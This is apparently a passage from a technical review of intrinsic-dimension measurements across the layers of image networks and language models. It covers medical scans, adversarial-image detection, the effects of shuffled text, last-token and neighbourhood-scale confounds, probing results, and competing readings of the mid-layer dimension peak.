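Schulte estimated the intrinsic dimension of ResNet-34's layers separately for several ImageNet categories, and the estimate rose in the early layers for each category. The rise therefore doesn't come from mixing categories that form separate clouds. His proof also covers this case, because it applies to each separate surface.

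In a much larger comparison, Doimo measured the intrinsic dimension of ResNet-152's output for 895 categories, using 1,300 training images from each. The dimension averaged 19 and ranged from 13 to 29, with half the categories between 18 and 21. A category's dimension had almost no relation to how accurately the network classified it. These measurements cover a wide range of subjects, but only at the output layer, which is at the opposite end of the network from the peak in dimension.

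### Medical scans

Scans differ from photographs much more than one animal differs from another. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, measured whole profiles for seven sets of medical images and four sets of other images. They trained six convolutional networks on each set to separate two categories, such as scans with and without a tumour, and used 1,750 training images for the estimates. Their estimator used 20 neighbours per point. Depth here is the share of the network's layers before the peak:

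| Images | Depth of the peak | Height of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.40 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.65 | 39 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.77 | 26 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.47 | 14 |
| Brain MRI | 0.40 | 21 |
| Breast MRI | 0.23 | 23 |
| Prostate MRI | 0.05 | 6 |
| Brain CT | 0.33 | 17 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.40 | 34 |
| Bone and joint X-ray | 0.40 | 21 |
| Knee X-ray | 0.65 | 26 |

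The peak averaged a height of 21 at a depth of 0.35 for medical images, and a height of 29 at a depth of 0.57 for the others. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that diagnosis depends on less abstract features than object recognition does, so the network can prepare them in fewer layers.

The individual values don't support a general difference between scans and photographs. ImageNet has the same peak depth as three of the medical sets, and without the prostate scans the medical average is also 0.40. The non-medical average is higher because of the other three non-medical sets, whose images are 28 or 32 pixels wide. Konz and Mazurowski enlarged every image to 224 pixels, which makes such small images blurry. The first layers process only a few pixels at a time, and in a blurry image those pixels may vary little, which could delay the peak. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging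 them again would show whether resolution matters.

Across the eleven datasets, the height of the peak was roughly twice the estimated dimension of the raw pixels, and the two correlated strongly (0.89). More varied sets of images therefore tend to produce higher peaks. But each dataset had its own networks, so this correlation doesn't show how a network trained on photographs would respond to scans.

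These heights are also not comparable with those from other studies, because the estimators, the number of images and the training all differ. Ansuini and colleagues found peaks between 100 and 120 for ImageNet photographs in the same two families of network, compared with 39 here.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Ma, Li and colleagues proposed a way of detecting such images in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). They estimate the dimension around a single image at each layer, rather than the dimension of a whole cloud. The estimate is

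d(x) = k / Σ log(r_k/r_i),

where r_i is the distance from image x to its i-th nearest neighbour and the sum runs over the k nearest. In d dimensions, the average of log(r_k/r_i) is about 1/d, so its reciprocal gives the dimension.

The neighbours come from a random batch of images. According to *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022), which applies the method to brain recordings, Ma and colleagues argued that adversarial images should have far higher values than ordinary ones, and could tell them apart using k = 20 neighbours from batches of only 100 images. Each image's "local" neighbourhood therefore contains a fifth of the batch.

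An adversarial image can have a high estimated dimension even if adversarial images don't form a high-dimensional cloud. Suppose that an image has 20 neighbours at distances between 1 and 2, and that an attack moves it 3 units at right angles to the cloud. The distances are now between √(9 + 1) = 3.16 and √(9 + 4) = 3.61. The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from 2 to 1.14, and the estimated dimension more than triples. The ordinary images haven't moved, so the profile of their cloud would be the same.

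Adversarial images seem to lie off the cloud of ordinary images. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) measures how far off CIFAR-10 adversarial images lie at each layer of VGG-13 and two vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The distance was greatest at the first layer of VGG-13 and slightly later, but still in the initial layers, in the transformers. This distance is not a dimension, but it would tend to raise a local estimate of dimension in the same layers.

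The local estimate also doesn't rise reliably enough to identify every attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested a detector based on it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector's performance depended heavily on the attack's confidence setting, which controls how strongly the altered image pushes the network towards the wrong answer. It performed poorly when trained on a mixture of settings, and was ineffective on images made to fool a different network. A higher local dimension is therefore a feature of some attacks on some networks rather than of adversarial images in general.

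Another approach is to measure the change that an alteration causes. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) describes taking the difference between each image's activations before and after the alteration, then applying TwoNN and principal component analysis to these differences at each layer. The dimension of the differences doesn't determine the dimension of the altered images' activations. If an alteration shifted every image's activations by the same vector, the differences would form a single point, with dimension 0, but the altered activations would have the same dimension as the originals.

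### What detectors leave unknown

Two recent studies use the middle layers to recognise unusual images. *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) finds the usual single hump in the dimension profiles of DINOv2 and CLIP, two networks that produce general-purpose image representations. The paper links the hump to earlier theoretical work in which a higher dimension makes it easier for a small change to push an image into an adversarial region. It argues that the difference in robustness between the representations of real and generated images is largest at some intermediate layer, so a detector should use that layer rather than the output.

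That argument concerns how much a representation changes when the image changes slightly. Two point clouds can have identical intrinsic-dimension profiles and still be easy to separate because they are in different places, so successful detection doesn't imply that generated images have a higher or lower peak than real ones.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses the path that an image's representation takes from layer to layer. Information about this path improved both the detection of out-of-distribution images and the classification of ordinary and shifted ones, by an amount that depended on the network and the type of shift. Unfamiliar images can therefore take a recognisably different path through the network. But a cloud's dimension depends on the distances between images at a given layer, which the path of a single image doesn't determine.

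A direct test would run equal numbers of ordinary, blurred, noisy and out-of-distribution images through the same trained network and estimate the dimension at every layer. If the images are random noise, with every pixel varying independently, the set of inputs has as many dimensions as an image has pixel values, far more than any estimator can recover from a few thousand images. A fall in the estimate over the first layers might then only reflect the estimator's limited range.

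### Comparison with text

The peak depends on training for both images and text. Ansuini and colleagues found a nearly flat profile in an untrained VGG-16, and the untrained Pythia had no peak either.

However, the rise in one experiment and the fall in the other come from different kinds of change, so the altered digits aren't an image version of shuffled text. Random brightness distorts the cloud at the input, and the network learns to undo the distortion. Shuffling a corpus leaves the cloud unchanged before the first layer but changes what a fixed network can compute from it.

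A closer counterpart would be to cut photographs into square tiles and rearrange them, which preserves colours and small textures but breaks up objects. In a vision transformer, these images would give both kinds of cloud, one with a point per image and the other with a point per patch of a single image. If the account based on varying features also holds for images, rearranging the tiles should lower the peak in the first cloud and raise it in the second. The second measurement would need larger images or smaller patches than usual, because a standard 224-pixel image split into 16-pixel patches has only 196 patches, well below the 500 or so points that Viswanathan and colleagues wanted.

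## What the changes imply about the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues go from a change in geometry to a conclusion about content. Shuffling a corpus destroys grammar and meaning, and it also flattens the peak. They infer that the peak marks the layers where a language model first completes an abstract analysis of its input, one that concerns syntax and meaning rather than particular words. The inference needs three premises:

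- Estimates from ordinary and shuffled text are comparable, so the drop reflects a difference between the two clouds.
- The peak falls because grammar and meaning are gone, and not only because the text is unfamiliar or unpredictable.
- The peak layers hold the abstract content that shuffling destroys.

### What an estimate can measure

The most basic problem for comparing estimates is Schulte's point that the true dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero. The proof is short. Because the vocabulary is finite, one could number all possible texts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each text has one hidden state per layer. Take a text that occurs with probability c. However small a ball one draws around its hidden state, the ball contains at least a share c of the data. The pointwise dimension is the limit of

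log(share of the data in the ball) / log r

as the radius r shrinks to zero. The share never falls below c, so the ratio is at most log c / log r, which goes to zero. The true dimension is therefore zero at every layer, for ordinary and shuffled text alike.

Schulte exempts images from this argument because one image can change smoothly into another, while nothing comparable lies between two tokens. The light an image records is also continuous, even if the stored pixel values are not.

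The result is correct, but it matters only at extremely small distances. A 20-token text with an average surprisal of 4 nats per token has a probability of about e^(−80), or 10^(−35). With distances measured in units of the cloud's overall size, a ball of radius 0.001 gives a bound of 35/3, or about 12. The bound falls below 1 only for radii under 10^(−35). GRIDE uses the distances between 10,000 sampled texts, which are vastly larger. Any cloud simulated on a computer is also a finite set, yet TwoNN estimated the dimension of a rolled-up sheet as 2.01.

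So an estimate of 30 doesn't mean that a layer stores 30 variables, but two estimates can still show a difference between two clouds at the same scale. Schulte's other result, that a layer can't raise the true dimension, also allows for such a difference, because it applies to successive layers for one set of inputs and doesn't limit how two sets of inputs differ at the same layer.

It is harder to say what the estimates do describe. Schulte thinks they describe how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, and rules out two other explanations for the early rise. The number of coordinates can't cause the rise, because it stays at 4,096 throughout. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two hidden states point in the same direction, can't either, because it barely changes with depth (about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, and 0.8 in Pythia). But hidden states do get longer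 from layer to layer, and the distances between neighbours grow with them.

Growing length alone can't explain a rise in the estimate, because doubling every distance leaves the ratios unchanged. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are 10 and 11 units away. The ratio μ is 1.1, and the single-ratio estimate, log 2 / log μ, is 7.3. Adding 10 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.05 and raises the estimate to 14.2. The estimate rises when something pushes near and far neighbours away by similar amounts.

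Context could raise the intrinsic dimension. If a layer adds to each text's hidden state a vector of length a, at right angles to all the existing hidden states and to the vectors it adds for other texts, every squared distance between hidden states grows by 2a². Near and far distances then become more alike, and the variance spreads over more directions. Both would happen because the layer has added information that differs from text to text.

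### Last words and neighbourhood scale

The last token poses a more practical threat to comparisons. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built eleven sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Each passage has three full sentences and part of a fourth, which stops at a noun. The number of different final nouns in a set ranges from one to 10,000. They estimated the dimension with GRIDE at six scales, mainly in Qwen3 8B.

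Across the sets, the estimated dimension fell as the number of nouns increased, then rose, then levelled off.

The explanation is that passages ending in the same word have similar hidden states. With N passages and n equally common nouns, each noun ends m = N/n passages. GRIDE compares two neighbours, and K here denotes the rank of the farther one. If K is less than m, both neighbours can end in the same noun as the point itself, and the estimate describes how one word's hidden states vary with context. If K/2 is at least m, both neighbours must end in other nouns, and the estimate describes how the nouns differ. The switch begins at

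n = N/K.

For 10,000 passages and the 64th neighbour, the change begins at about 156 nouns and is complete at about 313. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against K/m, the curves from all six scales nearly coincided without any fitted parameters.

This effect can reverse a conclusion. In a sample of over 2,600 nouns and about 43 prepositions, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions at almost every layer of Qwen3. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

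The corpus shuffle keeps the mix of last tokens, so it avoids the simplest version of the problem, but the choice of scale reintroduces it. For Llama on BookCorpus, Cheng and colleagues compared the 32nd and 64th neighbours for ordinary text and the 128th and 256th for shuffled text. If a word ends 100 of the 10,000 sequences, both neighbours can end in that word in ordinary text, but neither can in shuffled text. For this word, the estimate for ordinary text describes variation between contexts, while the estimate for shuffled text describes variation between words.

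The template sentences of Lee and colleagues have the opposite problem, because the scale is the same but the last words differ. TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours. Each last word has about 200 intact sentences and usually about 12 shuffled ones, so K/m is about 0.01 for intact sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. In that range, more variety in the last word lowers the estimate. Some of the collapse would therefore occur even if the model extracted as much from shuffled sentences as from intact ones. How much is unclear, because Osman and colleagues didn't use neighbourhoods as small as two.

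Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, found a related effect in linear dimension. Amin added prompts to a cloud one topic at a time, measured how fast the participation ratio grew, and subtracted the growth for random sets of prompts of the same sizes. The remaining growth, called the shift, comes from the topics. Averaged over different topic orders, the shift was above chance at every layer of four Pythia models.

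Part of this shift in linear dimension came from the last tokens, mostly at the start of the network. When Amin gave every topic the same number of distinct last tokens, the shift before the first layer disappeared. The shift shrank by 65% to 100% in the first three layers, but by only 5% to 15% in the late ones.

Nearest-neighbour estimates are affected deeper into the network. In Qwen3's early and middle layers, almost all of a passage's nearest neighbours ended in the same word as the passage. This share fell only towards the end of the network, to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the sets with the most nouns.

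The order of adding topics to the cloud also matters. In the smallest model, adding them alphabetically gave a shift of 0.62 before the first layer, while averages over 200 random orders lay between 0.035 and 0.105. Arithmetic came first alphabetically, and its prompts ended in only two different words, so the cloud started with almost no variation. A study that builds a cloud from one kind of text after another should therefore average over orders. The shuffling experiments don't build clouds this way.

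Amin also derives how the participation ratio depends on the number of points. If the points follow a normal distribution whose true ratio is D, a sample of n gives about

D(n − 1) / (D + n).

With 1,000 points, true ratios of 100 and 200 are estimated at about 91 and 167. Estimates for clouds with the same number of points stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks. Haim and McNamee compared ordered and shuffled text using 1,000 sequences per condition, so their results may understate the difference.

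These requirements separate the comparisons between inputs:

| Comparison | Last tokens, or all tokens in a prompt | Neighbourhood scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary and shuffled corpus, OPT | Same mix | Same for two of three corpora |
| Ordinary and shuffled corpus, other four models | Same mix | Different in 11 of 12 pairs |
| Intact and shuffled template sentences | More varied after shuffling | Same |
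| Coordinated and subordinated sentences | Same | Same |
| Ordered and shuffled text ending in a full stop | Same | Not needed for the participation ratio |
| Ordinary and shuffled prompt | Same | Same |
| Prompt with and without random words | More varied with random words | Same |
| Two genres or two languages | Different | Varies by study |

The most reliable comparisons are the shuffled corpus in OPT, the grammatical pairs, the shuffled prompt and the text that always ends in a full stop. They are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. Differences between genres and languages are much less reliable, because the words themselves could cause them.

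### Lost meaning or lost predictability

Among grammatical sentences, subordinated ones have higher surprisal than coordinated ones and a higher intrinsic dimension. Shuffling a corpus also makes the text less predictable, but it lowers the peak dimension. The dimension therefore does not consistently rise or fall as text becomes less predictable.

Unfamiliarity fails as an explanation in a similar way. A sentence with four nested clauses about people dreaming, doubting and writing has a higher dimension than the same clauses joined by "and", even though the nested version is surely rarer in training data. This evidence is weaker, because nobody measured how often either construction occurs there.

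Predictability could still explain the changes if the dimension is highest for text of intermediate difficulty. A slightly harder sentence might give the network more to work out, while a shuffled one gives it nothing that it can work out. One could test this with last-token clouds by cutting each 20-token sequence into blocks of ten, five, two or one tokens and shuffling the blocks, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with long prompts. If the peak dimension rose and then fell as the blocks got smaller, this explanation would be plausible. A steady fall would count against it.

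The grammatical pairs also differ in linear dimension. Amin used the three contrasts to form groups of sentences, averaged over orders that kept each pair together, and compared the result with one obtained by randomly swapping the labels within pairs. In Pythia 2.8B, the real contrasts gave a larger shift than the swapped labels did at all 16 late layers. The excess was small, between 0.011 and 0.018, but it makes it less likely that the higher dimension of complex sentences is an artifact of nearest-neighbour estimates.

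None of this separates meaning from predictability within shuffled text itself. Two additional kinds of text would help:

- **Predictable nonsense.** Write a shuffled 20-token sequence twice in a row. Language models are good at copying, so the second copy is easy to predict, but it is as meaningless as the first. If the peak returned, predictability would matter more than meaning. The last token of the second copy is the same as that of the first, so the mix of last tokens would not change.
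- **Grammatical nonsense.** Replace every noun, verb and adjective with a random word of the same class, leaving the last word in place. The sentence keeps its grammar and loses its meaning. If the peak survived, grammar would account for more of it than meaning does.

Until someone runs experiments like these, the second premise remains unproven.

### What probes find at the peak

To test what the peak layers contain, Cheng and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of a text from its hidden state. They trained a separate probe for each layer on each of five tasks from a published collection. Each probe had one hidden layer of 200 units, and they repeated the training with five random seeds.

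| Task | What the probe must determine | Accuracy across the layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls into | Falls sharply from the start of the peak or shortly before |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Falls after the first few layers, then recovers after the peak |
| Bigram shift | Whether two adjacent words are in the wrong order | At or near its best within the peak |
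| Odd man out | Whether one noun or verb is a random substitute | At or near its best within the peak |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | At or near its best within the peak |

Superficial information declines around the peak in intrinsic dimension, while information about well-formedness and coherence reaches its maximum. The most persuasive detail is that in OPT, the peak comes much later than in the other models, and the changes in probe accuracy come later too. The syntactic and semantic results also held in Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters.

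The choice of tasks weakens the case somewhat. Cheng and colleagues left out three tasks, on verb tense and on whether the subject and object are singular or plural, because accuracy was close to its maximum across the layers. They suspected that the models relied on accidental cues in the data. Alternatively, the network may extract some grammatical information well before the peak. They left out two other tasks, on sentence structure, because the results were hard to interpret.

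Amin's results also suggest that early layers contain grammatical information. He trained a probe on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. On pairs left out of training, the probe identified the grammatical sentence 88% to 98% of the time at every layer of Pythia 2.8B after the embedding. This is an easier test than judging a single sentence, because the two sentences in a pair are nearly identical. Even so, the peak doesn't seem to mark where grammatical information in general first appears.

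A good probe result doesn't imply a high dimension. Deciding whether two words are in the wrong order needs only one number, which a cloud can hold along a single direction. After the peak, accuracy on the syntactic and semantic tasks stays roughly constant while the dimension falls, so the later layers hold the same information in a cloud of lower dimension. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model needs many dimensions to extract the information and then only passes it on. That is possible, but the probe results can't rule out a coincidence in timing.

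Amin shows more directly that probe results don't always match changes in dimension. After he removed the directions that separate the average hidden states of the eight topics, a probe could no longer identify the topic. The topics still raised the participation ratio more than chance at 28 of 33 layers of Pythia 2.8B, because the prompts within each topic vary in different ways. On BLiMP, the probe succeeded, but grammaticality had no detectable effect on the growth of the ratio.

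The largest gap in the argument is that the probes and the shuffling experiment used different texts. The probing texts were mostly coherent sentences, and even the corrupted ones had only one word, or a pair of words or clauses, out of place. The probe results describe what the peak layers hold when a sentence makes sense, but they don't show that the layers lose this content when the text is shuffled, or that losing it accounts for the drop in intrinsic dimension.

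Cheng and colleagues ran a shuffled baseline, on which the probes performed at chance. They describe it once as shuffling the examples' labels and once as shuffling the corpora. The first description is more detailed and makes more sense, since "are two adjacent words in the wrong order?" has no useful answer for a fully shuffled sentence. A baseline with shuffled labels shows that the probes weren't memorising arbitrary patterns, but it provides no evidence about shuffled text.

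### Neighbourhoods and transfer to other tasks

Information imbalance, the measure that compared paired sentences, provides evidence that doesn't require a classifier. Here the two clouds come from the same texts at different layers or in different models. Cheng and colleagues used it in three ways:

- From each layer to the first layer, the imbalance was high around the peak. Texts that are neighbours at the peak were far apart at the start, which suggests that the peak layers group texts by something other than their superficial form.
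- From each layer to the ones after it, they counted how many consecutive layers stayed at or below 0.1. This count dipped at the peak, so the neighbourhoods there soon give way to different ones.
- Between models, the imbalance was low where the two peaks met, so different models arrange the same texts similarly there. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which have the highest dimensions, predicted the neighbourhoods of the other models better than the reverse.

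The agreement between models is good evidence that the peak layers respond to something in the texts rather than to accidents of training. It could be abstract meaning or any other property useful to all the models. Low values also occurred outside the peaks.

The claim that representations at the peak no longer reflect superficial form is hard to reconcile with the results on last words. In a sample of 10,000 sequences, about 500 might end in "the". If a sequence and its nearest neighbour at the peak both end in "the", and the first layer groups texts by their last token, the neighbour's rank in the first layer is at most about 500, which corresponds to an imbalance of only 0.1. A high imbalance therefore requires many sequences whose nearest neighbours at the peak end in a different token. But Osman and colleagues found that neighbours in the middle layers nearly always end in the same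 word.

Both results can be true if the high imbalance comes mainly from rare last tokens. A sequence whose last token occurs only once in the sample must have a neighbour that ends in a different token. Computing the imbalance separately for common and rare last tokens would show whether the peak layers stop grouping texts by their last token.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the hidden states help with practical tasks. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to label 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative and 30,588 comments as toxic or harmless. In all five models, accuracy levelled off within the peak and stayed high in later layers.

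A classifier can often do both tasks from vocabulary alone, because "awful" usually signals a bad review and an insult usually signals a toxic comment, whatever the word order. One could test whether the classifiers rely on word order by applying them to reviews with shuffled words. If accuracy at the peak layers barely fell, successful transfer would be little evidence that those layers represent grammar or meaning that depends on word order.

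Where meaning appears also depends on the method used to find it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Valeriani and colleagues, working mostly on image and protein networks, had earlier located it in the low-dimensional valley after the peak. Valeriani's group averaged the hidden states of all tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which could account for the difference.

The evidence from probes, neighbourhoods and transfer tests is correlational because it comes from observing the hidden states without changing them. The layer-removal experiments on grammatical pairs do intervene, but removing a layer changes more than the intrinsic dimension, so they can't isolate its effect.

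### Three readings of the peak

The evidence leaves at least three readings of what the height of the peak reflects:

- **Abstract meaning.** A higher peak means that the layer holds more abstract linguistic content.
- **Context features.** The peak reflects how many features the model has computed from the context and how many of them vary between the points of the cloud.
- **Spread or uncertainty.** The estimate describes how evenly variance is spread, as Schulte proposes. The spread grows when the model is less certain of the next token, as the results of Viswanathan and colleagues suggest.

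They predict different things for the changes to the input:

| Change | Observed dimension | Abstract meaning | Context features | Spread or uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle a corpus (one point per text) | Lower | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Shuffle a prompt (one point per token) | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Replace words in a prompt with random ones | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |
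| Replace tokens with the least predictable ones instead of random ones | Higher | No change | No clear prediction | Higher |
| Allow more free choices in a template | Higher | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Shuffle five-word sentences | About the same | Lower | About the same | Higher |
| Nest clauses instead of joining them | Higher from around the peak | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Centre-embed a clause instead of placing it at the end | Higher before the peak | No change | Higher, layers unspecified | Higher |
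| Add five worked examples | Higher | No clear prediction | Higher | Lower |

The hypothesis that the middle layers represent abstract meaning explains the corpus-shuffle result that suggested it, but it predicts the prompt-level results incorrectly. Viswanathan and colleagues appeal to the shared meaning of a prompt's tokens, which accounts for those results but makes the hypothesis the same as the context-features reading.

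Uncertainty explains the changes well when each point is a token but poorly when each point is a text. If uncertainty explained the peak, worked examples should also lower it, because they usually help the model answer, but Doimo and colleagues saw it rise.

The claim that intrinsic dimension reflects the spread of variance is harder to fault if it isn't tied to uncertainty, because it then predicts how different measures should agree rather than how an input should change them. The participation ratio and the 99% component count can't settle whether the claim is right, since one rose and the other fell when separate studies shuffled text. Computing the eigenvalue entropy for the original and shuffled corpora would be a fairer test.

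The context-features reading matches every row for which it makes a prediction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reading was designed to fit the two shuffling results and its other predictions rest on guesses about which features vary. It is also largely compatible with the spread-of-variance reading, since features that differ from text to text would spread the variance. The context-features reading suggests a cause for the shape of the cloud that the spread-of-variance reading describes.

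One could test these guesses by training a sparse autoencoder on a peak layer and counting the features that vary substantially among the points of each cloud. If the guesses are right, the count should fall when a corpus is shuffled, rise when a prompt is shuffled, and be about the same in the two shuffled clouds. Sorting the features into those tied to particular words, to grammar and to subject matter would then show how much of the peak is abstract in Cheng and colleagues' sense.

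Cheng and colleagues propose a causal test that limits the dimension of chosen layers while the model processes language. If limiting the peak layers damaged the model's handling of grammar and coherence much more than limiting other layers by the same amount, the high dimension would be contributing to that processing. If the damage were equal across layers, or if the model compensated by using other directions, the peak would be a by-product of the processing rather than necessary for it.
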